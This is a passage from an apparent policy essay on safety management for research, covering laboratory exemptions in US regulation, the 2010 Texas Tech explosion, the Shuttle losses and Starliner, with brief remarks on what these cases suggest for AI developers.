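This is the core of Leveson's case against Safety-II, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's proposal that organizations should study how things usually go right and try to make more of them do so. She finds the terms too vague to use, since a chemical plant can make something go right by meeting its daily quota and pollute a river on the same day. She also rejects Hollnagel's claim that ordinary safety work is mostly a reaction to accidents, because engineers have long tried to prevent them. I think she underrates studying ordinary work. Airlines learn a great deal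 from flights on which nothing went wrong, although they do it by searching those flights for anything abnormal.

She also makes a harsher claim against high-reliability theory, that organizations which followed its principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. But Grote notes that the expert panel on Texas City named an inadequate safety culture as a major cause, which is hard to reconcile with close adherence to a theory that emphasizes culture so heavily.

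Leveson's own method has a gap where research needs it most, because engineers can analyse a hazard only if they recognize the state that would be dangerous. She concedes that people usually discover the limits of safe operation only by crossing them, and that designers cannot always prepare for what they have not foreseen. The evidence that her method reduces accidents is also limited. She credits aviation's safety record to older forms of system safety engineering. For the newer version in healthcare, she lists about two dozen early studies that she calls very promising, but she does not compare accident rates.

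One application does bear directly on development work. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, from Congress down to the engineers. In the model, pushing for speed made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because haste created more rework. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from a simulation, but they suggest that a developer may save less time than it expects by cutting safety work.

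### Fitting the theories to research

Perrow observed that universities and research firms are complex without necessarily being high-risk. A failed experiment in one laboratory rarely disrupts the next. A hazardous research output can change that quickly. An escaped virus, for example, spreads while scientists are still working out how it behaves. In a study of the 1977 collision between two airliners on Tenerife, Weick argued that complexity and coupling can vary with the situation. A laboratory may be loosely coupled for years, then become tightly coupled when something escapes. Perrow would advise keeping its links to the outside few and closely watched, and giving up work that nobody can isolate.

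Vincent and Amalberti would let an organization accept more risk in return for freedom to experiment. This makes sense when the people taking the risk also stand to gain, as with a fishing crew, or when a patient would die without the treatment. It's much harder to defend when an accident would mostly hurt outsiders. Their scale also measures how often accidents happen but not how severe they are, so it doesn't distinguish a lost boat from an epidemic.

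Research organizations can adopt some sensible habits from high-reliability theory that take little effort, such as discussing small failures openly. Deferring to expertise, another of the theory's principles, needs more care, because the person who knows most about making a new organism or AI model may not know most about how it could cause harm.

Leveson's approach has an advantage here, because a constraint can sometimes work without a full description of the hazard. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Similarly, a laboratory that doesn't yet know what an alteration did to a virus can still require that the virus never leave a sealed room. Containment works less well when the organization intends to release what it makes.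 An AI developer can isolate a model during testing, but once it offers the model to the public, it needs constraints on what the model will do, and writing those requires knowing much more about the model. Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's hazard analysis to AI.

Grote, like Vincent and Amalberti, finds different modes of work inside a single organization. A hospital's blood transfusion service can run on strict procedures while its emergency surgeons improvise. The same surgical team may work one way on a well-staffed Tuesday morning and another way on a Sunday night. Vincent and Amalberti recommend giving scheduled and emergency surgery to separate teams so that emergencies don't keep disrupting routine work. They also say that even the most adaptive unit needs a core of procedures that everybody follows.

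A research organization could ask the same question about each unit. Electrical maintenance, waste disposal and the handling of gas cylinders resemble refinery work, so an ordinary safety management system should suit them, but new experiments may need something else.

Leveson objects to dividing things up this way because she sees safety as a property of the whole system. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, partly because separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable were made by people who did not know how those decisions would combine. Leveson sees the same pattern in hospital laboratories, where the errors that are hardest to prevent come from flawed communication between the laboratory and the doctor who receives the result.

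## What do existing safety laws do about research?

After OSHA issued the refinery rule in February 1992, the American Chemical Society asked it to confirm in writing that laboratories did not have to keep process files and review every change. OSHA did so, and other US rules make similar exceptions for research. The reasons for these exceptions may not hold for every kind of research.

### The letter to the chemists

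In a reply dated 24 June, OSHA (1992) said the refinery rule does not apply to laboratories, which it defined as workplaces that use "relatively small quantities" of hazardous chemicals on a "non-product basis". "Relatively small" means below the amounts at which the rule starts to apply, such as 10,000 pounds for flammable liquids.

OSHA's letter exempting laboratories changed little, because the rule never applied to chemicals below its threshold amounts. The society had asked about "laboratory and research operations", but OSHA answered only about laboratories. Large-scale research therefore stayed under the rule. A research building with 20,000 pounds of flammable solvent in one process, for example, would not count as a laboratory, however experimental the work.

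An OSHA official had also told the society by phone that laboratories already had their own standard, issued in 1990. CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* explains that OSHA's earlier exposure limits suited factories, where workers met large quantities of the same chemicals in repetitive processes, but laboratory staff handled small amounts of many chemicals and often changed their procedures. OSHA therefore let each employer write its own plan, so it had already accepted that rules made for repetitive work fit research badly.

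But the 1990 standard is mainly about poisons, carcinogens and other substances that are harmful through exposure. For chemicals that burn or explode, it requires training but no evaluation of the hazard. OSHA knew that the plans would miss some dangers and expected training and its other regulations to deal with them. The two rules could therefore both miss a few grams of a new explosive, because one applied only to larger amounts and the other dealt mainly with exposure.

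### An expert in place of a system

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a separate programme for chemical accidents that could harm people outside the site. It covers any facility where a process contains more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. *Threshold determination*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lets the facility leave out any amount of the substance that it makes or uses in a laboratory under the supervision of "a technically qualified individual".

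According to EPA's *What is the definition of a "technically qualified individual"?*, the supervisor must have enough education, training or experience to understand a chemical's health and environmental risks. The supervisor must also be responsible for enforcing experimental methods that minimize those risks, and for any safety assessments and clearances needed to buy, store, use or dispose of the chemical.

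EPA's exemption is broader than OSHA's because it applies regardless of the amount of a chemical in the laboratory. It replaces the hazard analysis, audits and management of change with the judgement of a qualified person, which it does not require anyone to check.

EPA's laboratory exemption does not cover specialty chemical production, work outside the laboratory, or pilot plants, which are small versions of a factory built to test a process. A pilot plant can be as experimental as a laboratory, but it handles amounts closer to a factory's. The agency also counts chemicals stored outside the laboratory, even if researchers will later use them inside it, as it explains in *If laboratory chemicals are stored outside the laboratory, are they exempt*.

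Both exemptions are reasonable for ordinary chemistry. Quantity is a fair guide to hazard when people know the chemical, since a tank of petrol can do far more damage than a flask of it. A supervisor who understands all the work in a room and sees most of it may learn little from filling in a hazard analysis. However, quantity is a poor guide when nobody has measured how dangerous a substance is per gram, and supervision works only if the supervisor finds out what people are doing.

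### Aircraft that nobody has approved yet

The 2024 extension of the US aviation rule added almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air tour providers, according to NBAA (2024), the business aviation trade association. A separate 2023 rule covers busier airports and those with international airline flights.

The FAA requires a safety management system even for an air tour business whose only pilot also refuels the aircraft and plans the flights. It dropped only the requirements that made no sense for a business that small, such as a reporting channel, since the pilot would be both sending and receiving the reports.

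The FAA's safety management rule applies to manufacturers once they have an approved design that somebody is producing or preparing to produce. According to *Safety Management Systems for Part 21 Type and Production Certificate Holders* (FAA, 2024), the rule does not cover a company with a type certificate for a product that nobody makes. By the same wording, it does not cover a start-up working on its first aircraft, because the start-up has no type certificate yet.

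An established manufacturer, by contrast, must include its development work in its safety management system, including design reviews, ground tests and flight tests. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put the system into operation. If a manufacturer finds a design error in aircraft already in service, the FAA advises it to deal with those aircraft and then look for the weakness in its design process that caused the error. The FAA evidently thinks a safety management system can govern development, at least in a company that already has approved products.

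The FAA controls experimental flights by issuing experimental certificates. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, their purposes include testing new design concepts and showing that a new aircraft meets the regulations. The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, the expected number of flights or the time needed, and the area where the flights will take place. A research certificate lasts at most three years before renewal.

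The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft having experimental certificates* (2010) limits an experimental aircraft to its stated purpose and to an area that the FAA assigns. According to LegalFix's reprint, the operator may leave that area only after showing that the aircraft is controllable throughout its normal speeds and manoeuvres and has no hazardous characteristics. eCFR's *Flight test areas* requires flight tests to take place over open water or sparsely populated land, with little other air traffic.

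This approach requires much less foresight than a refinery's hazard analysis, because nobody has to predict how a prototype will fail when few people are underneath it. The operator then gains more freedom by producing evidence. The pilot still bears the risk, and the approach protects outsiders only if a failure stays inside the test area.

### The explosion at Texas Tech

In October 2008 Texas Tech University joined a research programme on detecting explosives, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Its chemists made new compounds that might become a security threat and measured their properties. The compounds themselves were therefore the main hazard. The contracts required committees to approve experiments on people, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA in advance, but did not require this for experiments with explosives.

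Federal workplace rules did not apply to Texas Tech because it is a state university and Texas has not extended them to public employees. The university had voluntarily copied OSHA's laboratory standard, so its plan had the same gap. The plan required hazard assessments, written procedures and advance approval for certain chemicals that damage health, but not for chemicals that explode. A separate procedure on explosives covered training but none of those steps.

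The student at the centre of the accident was in his fifth year and had never worked with explosives before joining the project. He had no formal training in them, so he read the literature. The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per compound and told some students, expecting them to pass it on. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", meaning 200 to 300 milligrams.

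In December 2009 he and a first-year student began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed to test how easily it exploded by dropping a weight on samples from several heights, which took 15 to 20 milligrams per drop, and other tests needed more. Small batches might differ from one another, so the students decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams. This was good scientific practice, but the batch was about 100 times the limit, which they did not know about.

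They did not consult the professors, and no written policy required them to. They had found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and they assumed a larger amount would behave the same way.

On 7 January 2010 the older student noticed clumps in the product. He put about half of it into a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He wore goggles while he did this, but took them off when he walked away. He then came back without them to stir the compound "one more time", and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured one eye.

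### Testing the two exemptions

Ten grams is about 450,000 times less than the refinery rule's threshold for flammable liquids. The accident supports one part of the reasoning behind that threshold, since a small quantity did limited damage and hurt one person, but that person's injury was permanent. The threshold was designed to prevent disasters in refineries and cannot be used to determine how much of a new explosive a student can safely put in a mortar.

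Expert supervision did worse, because the professors knew enough about the danger to set a sensible limit, but the limit did not reach the students. Laboratory notebooks were incomplete and the professors did not check them consistently, while weekly meetings were mostly about results. Students had to judge when a decision was serious enough to raise, although it was the professors who had the experience to do so.

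The same research groups had a warning about three years earlier, when a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor asked at a group meeting how much there was and, on hearing the answer, immediately split it into smaller amounts. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the groups. In its public webinar slides, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011), the CSB asked whether luck had kept the 30 grams from detonating.

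In another incident, a reaction made loud bangs and a frightened student fled. The groups concluded that students should stay to brief the emergency services, but they did not ask whether anyone should have assessed the reaction beforehand.

University safety inspectors often found violations in the department's 118 laboratories, but they had no power to close a lab. They reported through the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over the professors. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them.

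### No method for work that keeps changing

Beyond Texas Tech, the CSB also found that nobody had written comprehensive guidance on evaluating hazards in research laboratories, though industry had plenty for its own work. One handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, ran to 550 pages and described 12 methods. The CSB reproduced part of the handbook's chart showing which methods suit which kinds of industrial work.

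| Method | Routine operation | Pilot plant | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review: inspect the plant and its procedures | Recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Checklist | Recommended | Recommended | Not recommended |
| Relative ranking: compare options by how hazardous they are | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |
| Preliminary hazard analysis: list the main dangers before details exist | Not recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
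| What-if: ask open questions about what could go wrong | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| What-if with a checklist | Recommended | Recommended | Not recommended |
| Hazard and operability study | Recommended | Recommended | Not recommended |

In a chart of hazard evaluation methods, only the what-if method suits both routine operation and research. The hazard and operability study does not suit research, presumably because researchers seldom have finished drawings to review. At Texas Tech, someone using the what-if method could have asked whether 10 grams would behave like 300 milligrams. But the chart was written for industry, and the CSB wanted worked examples to help academic researchers choose a method for a routine procedure, a modified experiment or something entirely new.

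The CSB also found no guidelines on management of change in laboratories, although experiments change all the time. *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory*, the National Research Council's standard guide, treated evaluating changes as part of everyday work, without specifying who should do it or when to involve someone more experienced.

The problem seems solvable. The US Department of Energy already required contractors to apply in writing if they wanted to depart from its explosives rules, and an experienced engineer reviewed each request. The CSB also cited an academic engineering laboratory whose researchers had learned to run hazard and operability studies and audit themselves, despite the handbook's advice. The difficulty in both cases is deciding which departures are large enough to need a review.

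After the explosion, every university in the programme stopped working with explosives until outside experts had reviewed its written procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. The experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, based on a US Navy judgement that this amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams. The limit still used quantity as a proxy for hazard, but it was now based on the injury that a particular kind of material could cause.

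Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controlled internal research money. It also made its biosafety committee responsible for explosives. The Department of Homeland Security began requiring a research safety plan, including independent expert review, from all the university centres it funded. The CSB asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on hazards in research laboratories, and the society has since published some.

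One accident cannot show how often laboratories fail in this way. The CSB had collected information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, but the United States had no national reporting system, so nobody could calculate an incident rate.

### When the experiment is full size

Exempting research because it uses small quantities makes sense only when the research is a small version of something larger. EPA's treatment of pilot plants follows that logic, but some research has no small version. A new spacecraft carries its full load of fuel on its first flight. A frontier AI developer trains its most capable model at full size and may then sell it, so OSHA's phrase "non-product basis" does not fit either. Weight is also the wrong measure for a virus, because viruses multiply, and biosafety rules depend mainly on the agent and the procedure.

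Expert supervision is unlikely to fill the gap. At Texas Tech, two professors lost track of a decision by two students in their own groups, and supervisors at a large developer have far more decisions to follow.

The rules for experimental flying work better for full-scale tests, because a full-size prototype can fly over the sea, away from people. A similar rule for AI would keep a new model away from the public until its developer had shown that it had no hazardous characteristics. This would be harder to show for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft, because test pilots can fly an aircraft through its whole range of normal speeds and manoeuvres, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a model might do.

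## What went wrong when NASA treated the Space Shuttle as a routine operation?

NASA had no smaller version of the Space Shuttle to learn on. Two astronauts were on board the first time the winged orbiter, its fuel tank and its two solid-fuel boosters flew together, in April 1981. After three more test flights, President Reagan announced on 4 July 1982 that the Shuttle was fully operational and would provide routine access to space. The next flight carried commercial satellites, and NASA planned to work up to 24 flights a year.

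Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, on the 113th. Each accident killed all seven people on board and began with a kind of damage that engineers had already found on earlier flights, measured, and entered in NASA's safety records.

### How NASA decided that a Shuttle could fly

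NASA was already doing much of what ICAO would later ask of airlines. Engineers examined how each Shuttle component could fail and put the most dangerous components on a critical items list. A "Criticality 1" component had no backup, and its failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA's design rules called for backups, so such a component could fly only with a waiver, a written decision to accept it without one.

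After each flight, engineers examined the returned hardware, reported anything abnormal, and took the reports through the flight readiness review for the next launch. A contractor first certified its hardware to the NASA office that managed it. That office then certified it to the managers of the whole programme, and senior officials met about two weeks before launch and again the day before. Each meeting was a hold point, a stage at which work stops until a named person or body has reviewed stated evidence and approved continuing.

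Any of these meetings could have grounded the Shuttle. But NASA's reviewers gradually stopped judging it against its written design, which is the standard a refinery uses when it reviews a change. When they found damage that the design did not allow, they began comparing it with damage on previous flights instead.

### The step that made erosion acceptable

Technicians assembled each booster from segments, and two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that the joint's design was faulty from the start. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not accept what early tests implied about the joint, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.

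After the second flight, in November 1981, technicians found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings. In December 1982 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1, because the second ring might not hold if the first failed. Managers then signed a waiver that let the Shuttle keep flying.

The decisive step came in early 1984, after the tenth flight, when gas had eroded the rings again. Thiokol compared the depth of the damage with laboratory tests in which damaged rings had still held pressure. Its engineers concluded that a ring could still seal after losing more rubber than it had on any flight so far. From then on, reviewers treated erosion as an expected condition with a safety margin, although the rings were not designed to erode.

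The physicist Richard Feynman attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix he wrote as a member of the commission. Officials had said that a ring that burned a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beams crack a third of the way through under a load they should carry easily. Such a bridge has no safety factor, he argued, because its beams should not have cracked.

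The signs got worse in 1985. A January flight launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past the first ring in a joint. On an April flight, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed and the second began to erode. NASA responded in July with a launch constraint, which barred the Shuttle from flying until somebody resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center waived it for each of the next six flights. The senior officials who ran the final reviews did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The Presidential Commission recorded that nobody identified a problem with the boosters in the last review before Challenger's launch.

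The forecast for launch day was far colder than for any earlier flight. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers warned in a teleconference the night before that cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. One engineer later testified that he had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally the people who wanted to launch had to prove it was safe. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and the Presidential Commission found that the team making the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one either.

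The engineers had better evidence than they realized. During the debate, people compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged joints, and no pattern stood out. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage, against three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. (That overstates the case a little, because anyone drawing the line now knows where to put it.)

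### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of these decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. She found the same sequence before one launch after another. A sign of danger appeared, NASA formally acknowledged the increased risk, and engineers reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk. The Shuttle then flew and returned, so the next review started from a higher level of accepted damage.

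Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular account that they broke them because they were in a hurry. Waivers were a legitimate procedure, engineers signed the analyses, and for years most of them believed what they signed. A safety audit that checked whether people had completed the required steps would have found few problems.

This finding is more awkward for safety management systems than misconduct would be, because the ordinary working cycle caused the harm. The reviewers wrote each new level of damage into the paperwork, so this was not quite the drift in daily practice that ICAO's manual warns about.

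### What 24 good flights were worth

Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The table shows the chance of no accidents in the Shuttle's first 24 flights, calculated as (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights.

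| True chance of loss per flight | Chance that the first 24 flights all succeed | Chance of at least two losses in 113 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 31% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 66% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 94% |

The middle column shows why 24 successes were weak evidence of safety, as the "rule of three" also implied. A vehicle with a 1-in-50 chance of killing its crew on each flight would have had a 62% chance of a perfect record when Challenger set off on the 25th flight. Managers would have expected that record if they were right, but it was also the most likely result if the engineers were right.

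After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints and flew 87 times without a loss before the Columbia accident. This run of successes was longer than the one before Challenger, and it misled people again. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss on each flight would complete 87 flights without a loss about 42% of the time.

Two losses in 113 flights is a rate of about 1 in 57, which for practical purposes rules out the managers' estimate and fits the engineers'. Even after 113 flights, the standard 95% interval was wide, from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 465. The calculation also treats every flight as a trial of the same vehicle, although NASA kept changing the Shuttle.

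### Foam becomes a maintenance problem

The Shuttle's external tank held very cold liquid fuel, so the manufacturer covered it with insulating foam. The specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, whose heat-resistant tiles and panels were fragile. But Columbia came back from the first Shuttle flight with so much damage that technicians replaced more than 300 tiles.

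Over 22 years, NASA came to regard foam strikes as a "maintenance" issue to fix between flights, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Dozens of times, engineers repaired the tiles and the next flight went well. NASA's vocabulary made this view easier to hold. It called a problem "in-family" if it had experienced, analysed and understood that problem before. NASA classed foam loss as in-family because it was so familiar, although nobody understood why the foam came off.

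In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the ramp covering one of the struts between the tank and the orbiter, and dented a booster. Managers could have classified this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve or formally accept the problem before flying again. Instead, they asked for a study of the cause, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia was due home.

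Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. At 81.7 seconds, foam from the same part of the tank hit the front edge of the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and formed a team to assess it. The team used a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam, and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Programme managers refused because they thought the pictures were unnecessary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overwhelming evidence that leaders had decided the strike was a maintenance problem long before anyone had analysed it.

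The engineers again had to show that the vehicle was unsafe before they could get the evidence that might show it. Managers also assumed, without study, that nothing could be done for a damaged orbiter. NASA studied the question after the accident and concluded that a rescue by Atlantis, which technicians were already preparing for its next flight, would have been difficult but feasible.

Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February with a hole in its wing, and hot gas melted the structure from inside.

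### Operational or developmental?

The Columbia board listed several organizational causes, including budget constraints, schedule pressure, barriers that kept people from communicating about safety, and "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental". Engineers already know how an operational vehicle behaves and can treat an unexpected event as a departure to correct, but they are still learning how a developmental vehicle behaves, so every flight is partly a test. NASA had relied on past success instead of running tests to find out why parts of the Shuttle did not perform to specification.

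Treating the Shuttle as routine affected how NASA organized its safety work. In the 1990s it handed most Shuttle operations to a single contractor and brought its inspections into line with ISO 9000, a quality management standard widely used in manufacturing. Its staff moved from "oversight", which meant inspecting the work themselves, to "insight", which meant reviewing the contractor's data. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the change cut mandatory inspections by more than half. The board noted that the standard came from industrial environments very different from the Shuttle programme. NASA was applying a management system from routine industry to a vehicle that was still experimental.

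NASA had also failed repeatedly to make its safety staff independent. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The problem remained when Columbia flew. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to each launch, alongside NASA and its contractor.

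The board compared NASA with organizations that had better safety records. The US Navy had run its nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its separate SUBSAFE programme, which guards submarines against flooding, began two months after the Navy lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Navy limited a submarine's depth and manoeuvres until the submarine passed recertification. In both programmes, only the people responsible for the technical requirements can waive them, and they do not answer to the managers in charge of cost and schedule.

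The board also examined the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The rockets it checked had a 2.9% failure rate, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets, and the board credited the checks with much of the difference. But the two groups also differed in rockets, payloads and budgets, which weakens the comparison. The Shuttle's loss rate of 1.8% was lower than both.

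### What the board asked for and what NASA did

The board recommended three organizational changes. The first was an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would set technical standards, grant any waivers, verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly. The second was to give NASA's safety office its own budget and direct control of the Shuttle's safety staff. The third was a stronger systems integration office, because the tank, the boosters and the orbiter had separate managers. The existing integration office did not cover the orbiter, so the tank's managers could treat foam as a minor nuisance while the orbiter's managers treated it as a repair job.

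NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer in 2005 and redesigned it a year later. Since then engineers, safety staff and medical staff have each had a line to senior management that bypasses the programme manager, and a formal procedure for dissent. NASA ran most of this through its field centres, which also depend on the programmes for their work, so there was less separation than the board wanted.

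On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam. It missed the orbiter, but NASA still stopped flying for another year to deal with it. This was a real change from 1984, when NASA's reviewers saw O-ring erosion and calculated how much more they could tolerate. The Shuttle made 22 flights between Columbia and its retirement in 2011, all without loss. A vehicle with a 1 in 50 chance of loss on each flight would do that about 64% of the time, so the record alone is weak evidence that the reforms made the Shuttle safer.

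### Starliner

After the Shuttle, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop their own spacecraft and agreed to buy rides from them. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, flew twice without a crew, in 2019 and 2022, and thrusters failed both times. After the first flight, NASA announced that an independent review had found organizational as well as technical causes.

In June 2024 two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, took Starliner to the International Space Station. On the approach five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. A planned stay of eight to 14 days turned into months while engineers tested thrusters on the ground. NASA brought the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent, leaving only one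 to control that axis. Losing that one too would have killed anyone on board.

NASA published its investigators' report on Starliner in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators found that tests before the first flight had shown that heat could push the thrusters past the limits for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that earlier investigations had often stopped short of the direct cause or had accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA had come to accept the Shuttle's O-ring problems in much the same way, although with Starliner this took only two earlier flights.

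Some people interviewed in the Starliner investigation's 66 sessions felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Thiokol's engineers made the same complaint in 1986. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the investigators noted that several leaders came from Shuttle operations. Some witnesses suspected that those leaders saw accepting the risk as the only real way to bring the crew home, as it usually had been on the Shuttle, whose crews often had nowhere else to go. The Starliner crew could wait on the station for another spacecraft.

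In the same passage, technical authorities, whose independence the board had argued for, were among those who felt that managers undervalued or ignored their advice. But the Columbia reforms gave them somewhere else to take that advice. More senior officials stepped in to ensure that engineers did more analysis before anyone decided how the crew would return, and the final decision went against what the programme's leaders had pressed for. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, never got the photographs they had asked for. The argument over the crew's return might have ended differently if NASA had not had another company's capsule available.

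### Who decides that something has gone wrong?

When Starliner lost control in 2024, NASA declared neither a mishap nor a close call. About 20 months later, in February 2026, it classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category. That category includes the two Shuttle losses, but also any unexpected departure from controlled flight and any accident that does more than $2 million of damage.

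NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, argued that a prompt declaration would have settled who had authority over the crew's return. Its report for 2025, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, described "a diffusion of safety accountability" and recommended that NASA make such declarations mandatory. The board's technical authority would have had the power to decide what counted as an anomaly.

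The panel's view had changed considerably from a year earlier, when it commended the agency's handling of the mission, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. Outside assessments also shifted before Columbia. In 1996 the panel found that the new Shuttle contract had not created unacceptable risks, but three years later another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk. Outside advisers rely heavily on what management shows them, so they are a useful check but a poor substitute for people inside who can stop the work.

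NASA has since changed leaders and procedures in the programme. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), engineers had closed 22 of 28 anomalies from the flight by June 2026, but not the overheating around the thrusters. The next flight, in January 2027, will carry no crew. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reported that astronauts will not fly on Starliner until 2028, because further safety redesigns could take months or years.

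In its 2025 report, the panel also objected to a "stacking of firsts" on Artemis III, a planned landing in NASA's Moon programme that would have combined a new lander, new spacesuits, refuelling in orbit and a landing site near the lunar south pole. Isaacman turned the flight into a docking test in Earth orbit. At its October 2026 meeting, the panel welcomed that change but found the same problem in Artemis IV, now the first planned landing. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reported that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing beforehand and does not require that lander to show it can return to lunar orbit. The panel wants a test plan for each objective, spread over more flights.

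### Wrong system, or a sound one under pressure?

One explanation is that NASA had adequate procedures but lacked the time or money to follow them. Much of the evidence fits. Before Columbia, headquarters had fixed February 2004 as the date for completing a major stage of the space station, and grounding the Shuttle over foam would have meant missing that date. Years of cuts had also reduced the safety staff's numbers and status. During the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and it now says that this goal influenced engineering decisions. The pressure continues, as the agency's workforce is heading for about 15,000, its smallest since 1960.

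The key approvals did not need much pressure to get through, which weakens this explanation. Reviewers saw Thiokol's 1984 analysis as competent engineering, and foam loss became "in-family" over two decades in which schedules both tightened and relaxed. More staff holding the same reviews would probably have passed the same damage, because the reviews counted each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. That reasoning suits an airline with millions of similar flights, but the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

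Starliner is also evidence against blaming pressure alone. By then NASA had technical authorities, a dissent procedure and two famous accidents to learn from, and it officially called the mission a test flight. But it had bought the spacecraft through a contract meant for services, and its investigators named the resulting "hands-off" approach as a root cause. Boeing was still developing the vehicle, but NASA had again managed it as though it were finished.

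The Navy's reactor and submarine safety staff are protected from cost and schedule pressure, but the Navy also has thousands of reactor-years of experience with designs that change slowly. Nobody can tell from that record how much of the safety comes from the staff's independence, which NASA could copy, and how much comes from repetition, which it could not.

On balance, the wrong kind of system explains more than schedule and budget pressure does. It accounts for how reviewers came to approve each warning sign, while the pressure helps explain why managers seldom reopened the question. The distinction matters for any research organization that borrows from NASA, because critical items lists, hold points and a route for dissent helped when people used them, and none of them depends on routine flying. The dangerous part was a rule of thumb used throughout the reviews, which treated a departure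 from the design as understood once a few flights had survived it. Under the board's proposal, someone with no launch date to meet would have decided whether it was understood.

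## What happened when national laboratories were required to run one?

NASA adopted management methods from industry piecemeal, but the US Department of Energy wrote a complete safety management system into the contracts of the companies and universities that run its national laboratories, knowing that much of the laboratories' work was research. The system, Integrated Safety Management, dates from the 1990s, so there are about three decades of experience with it.

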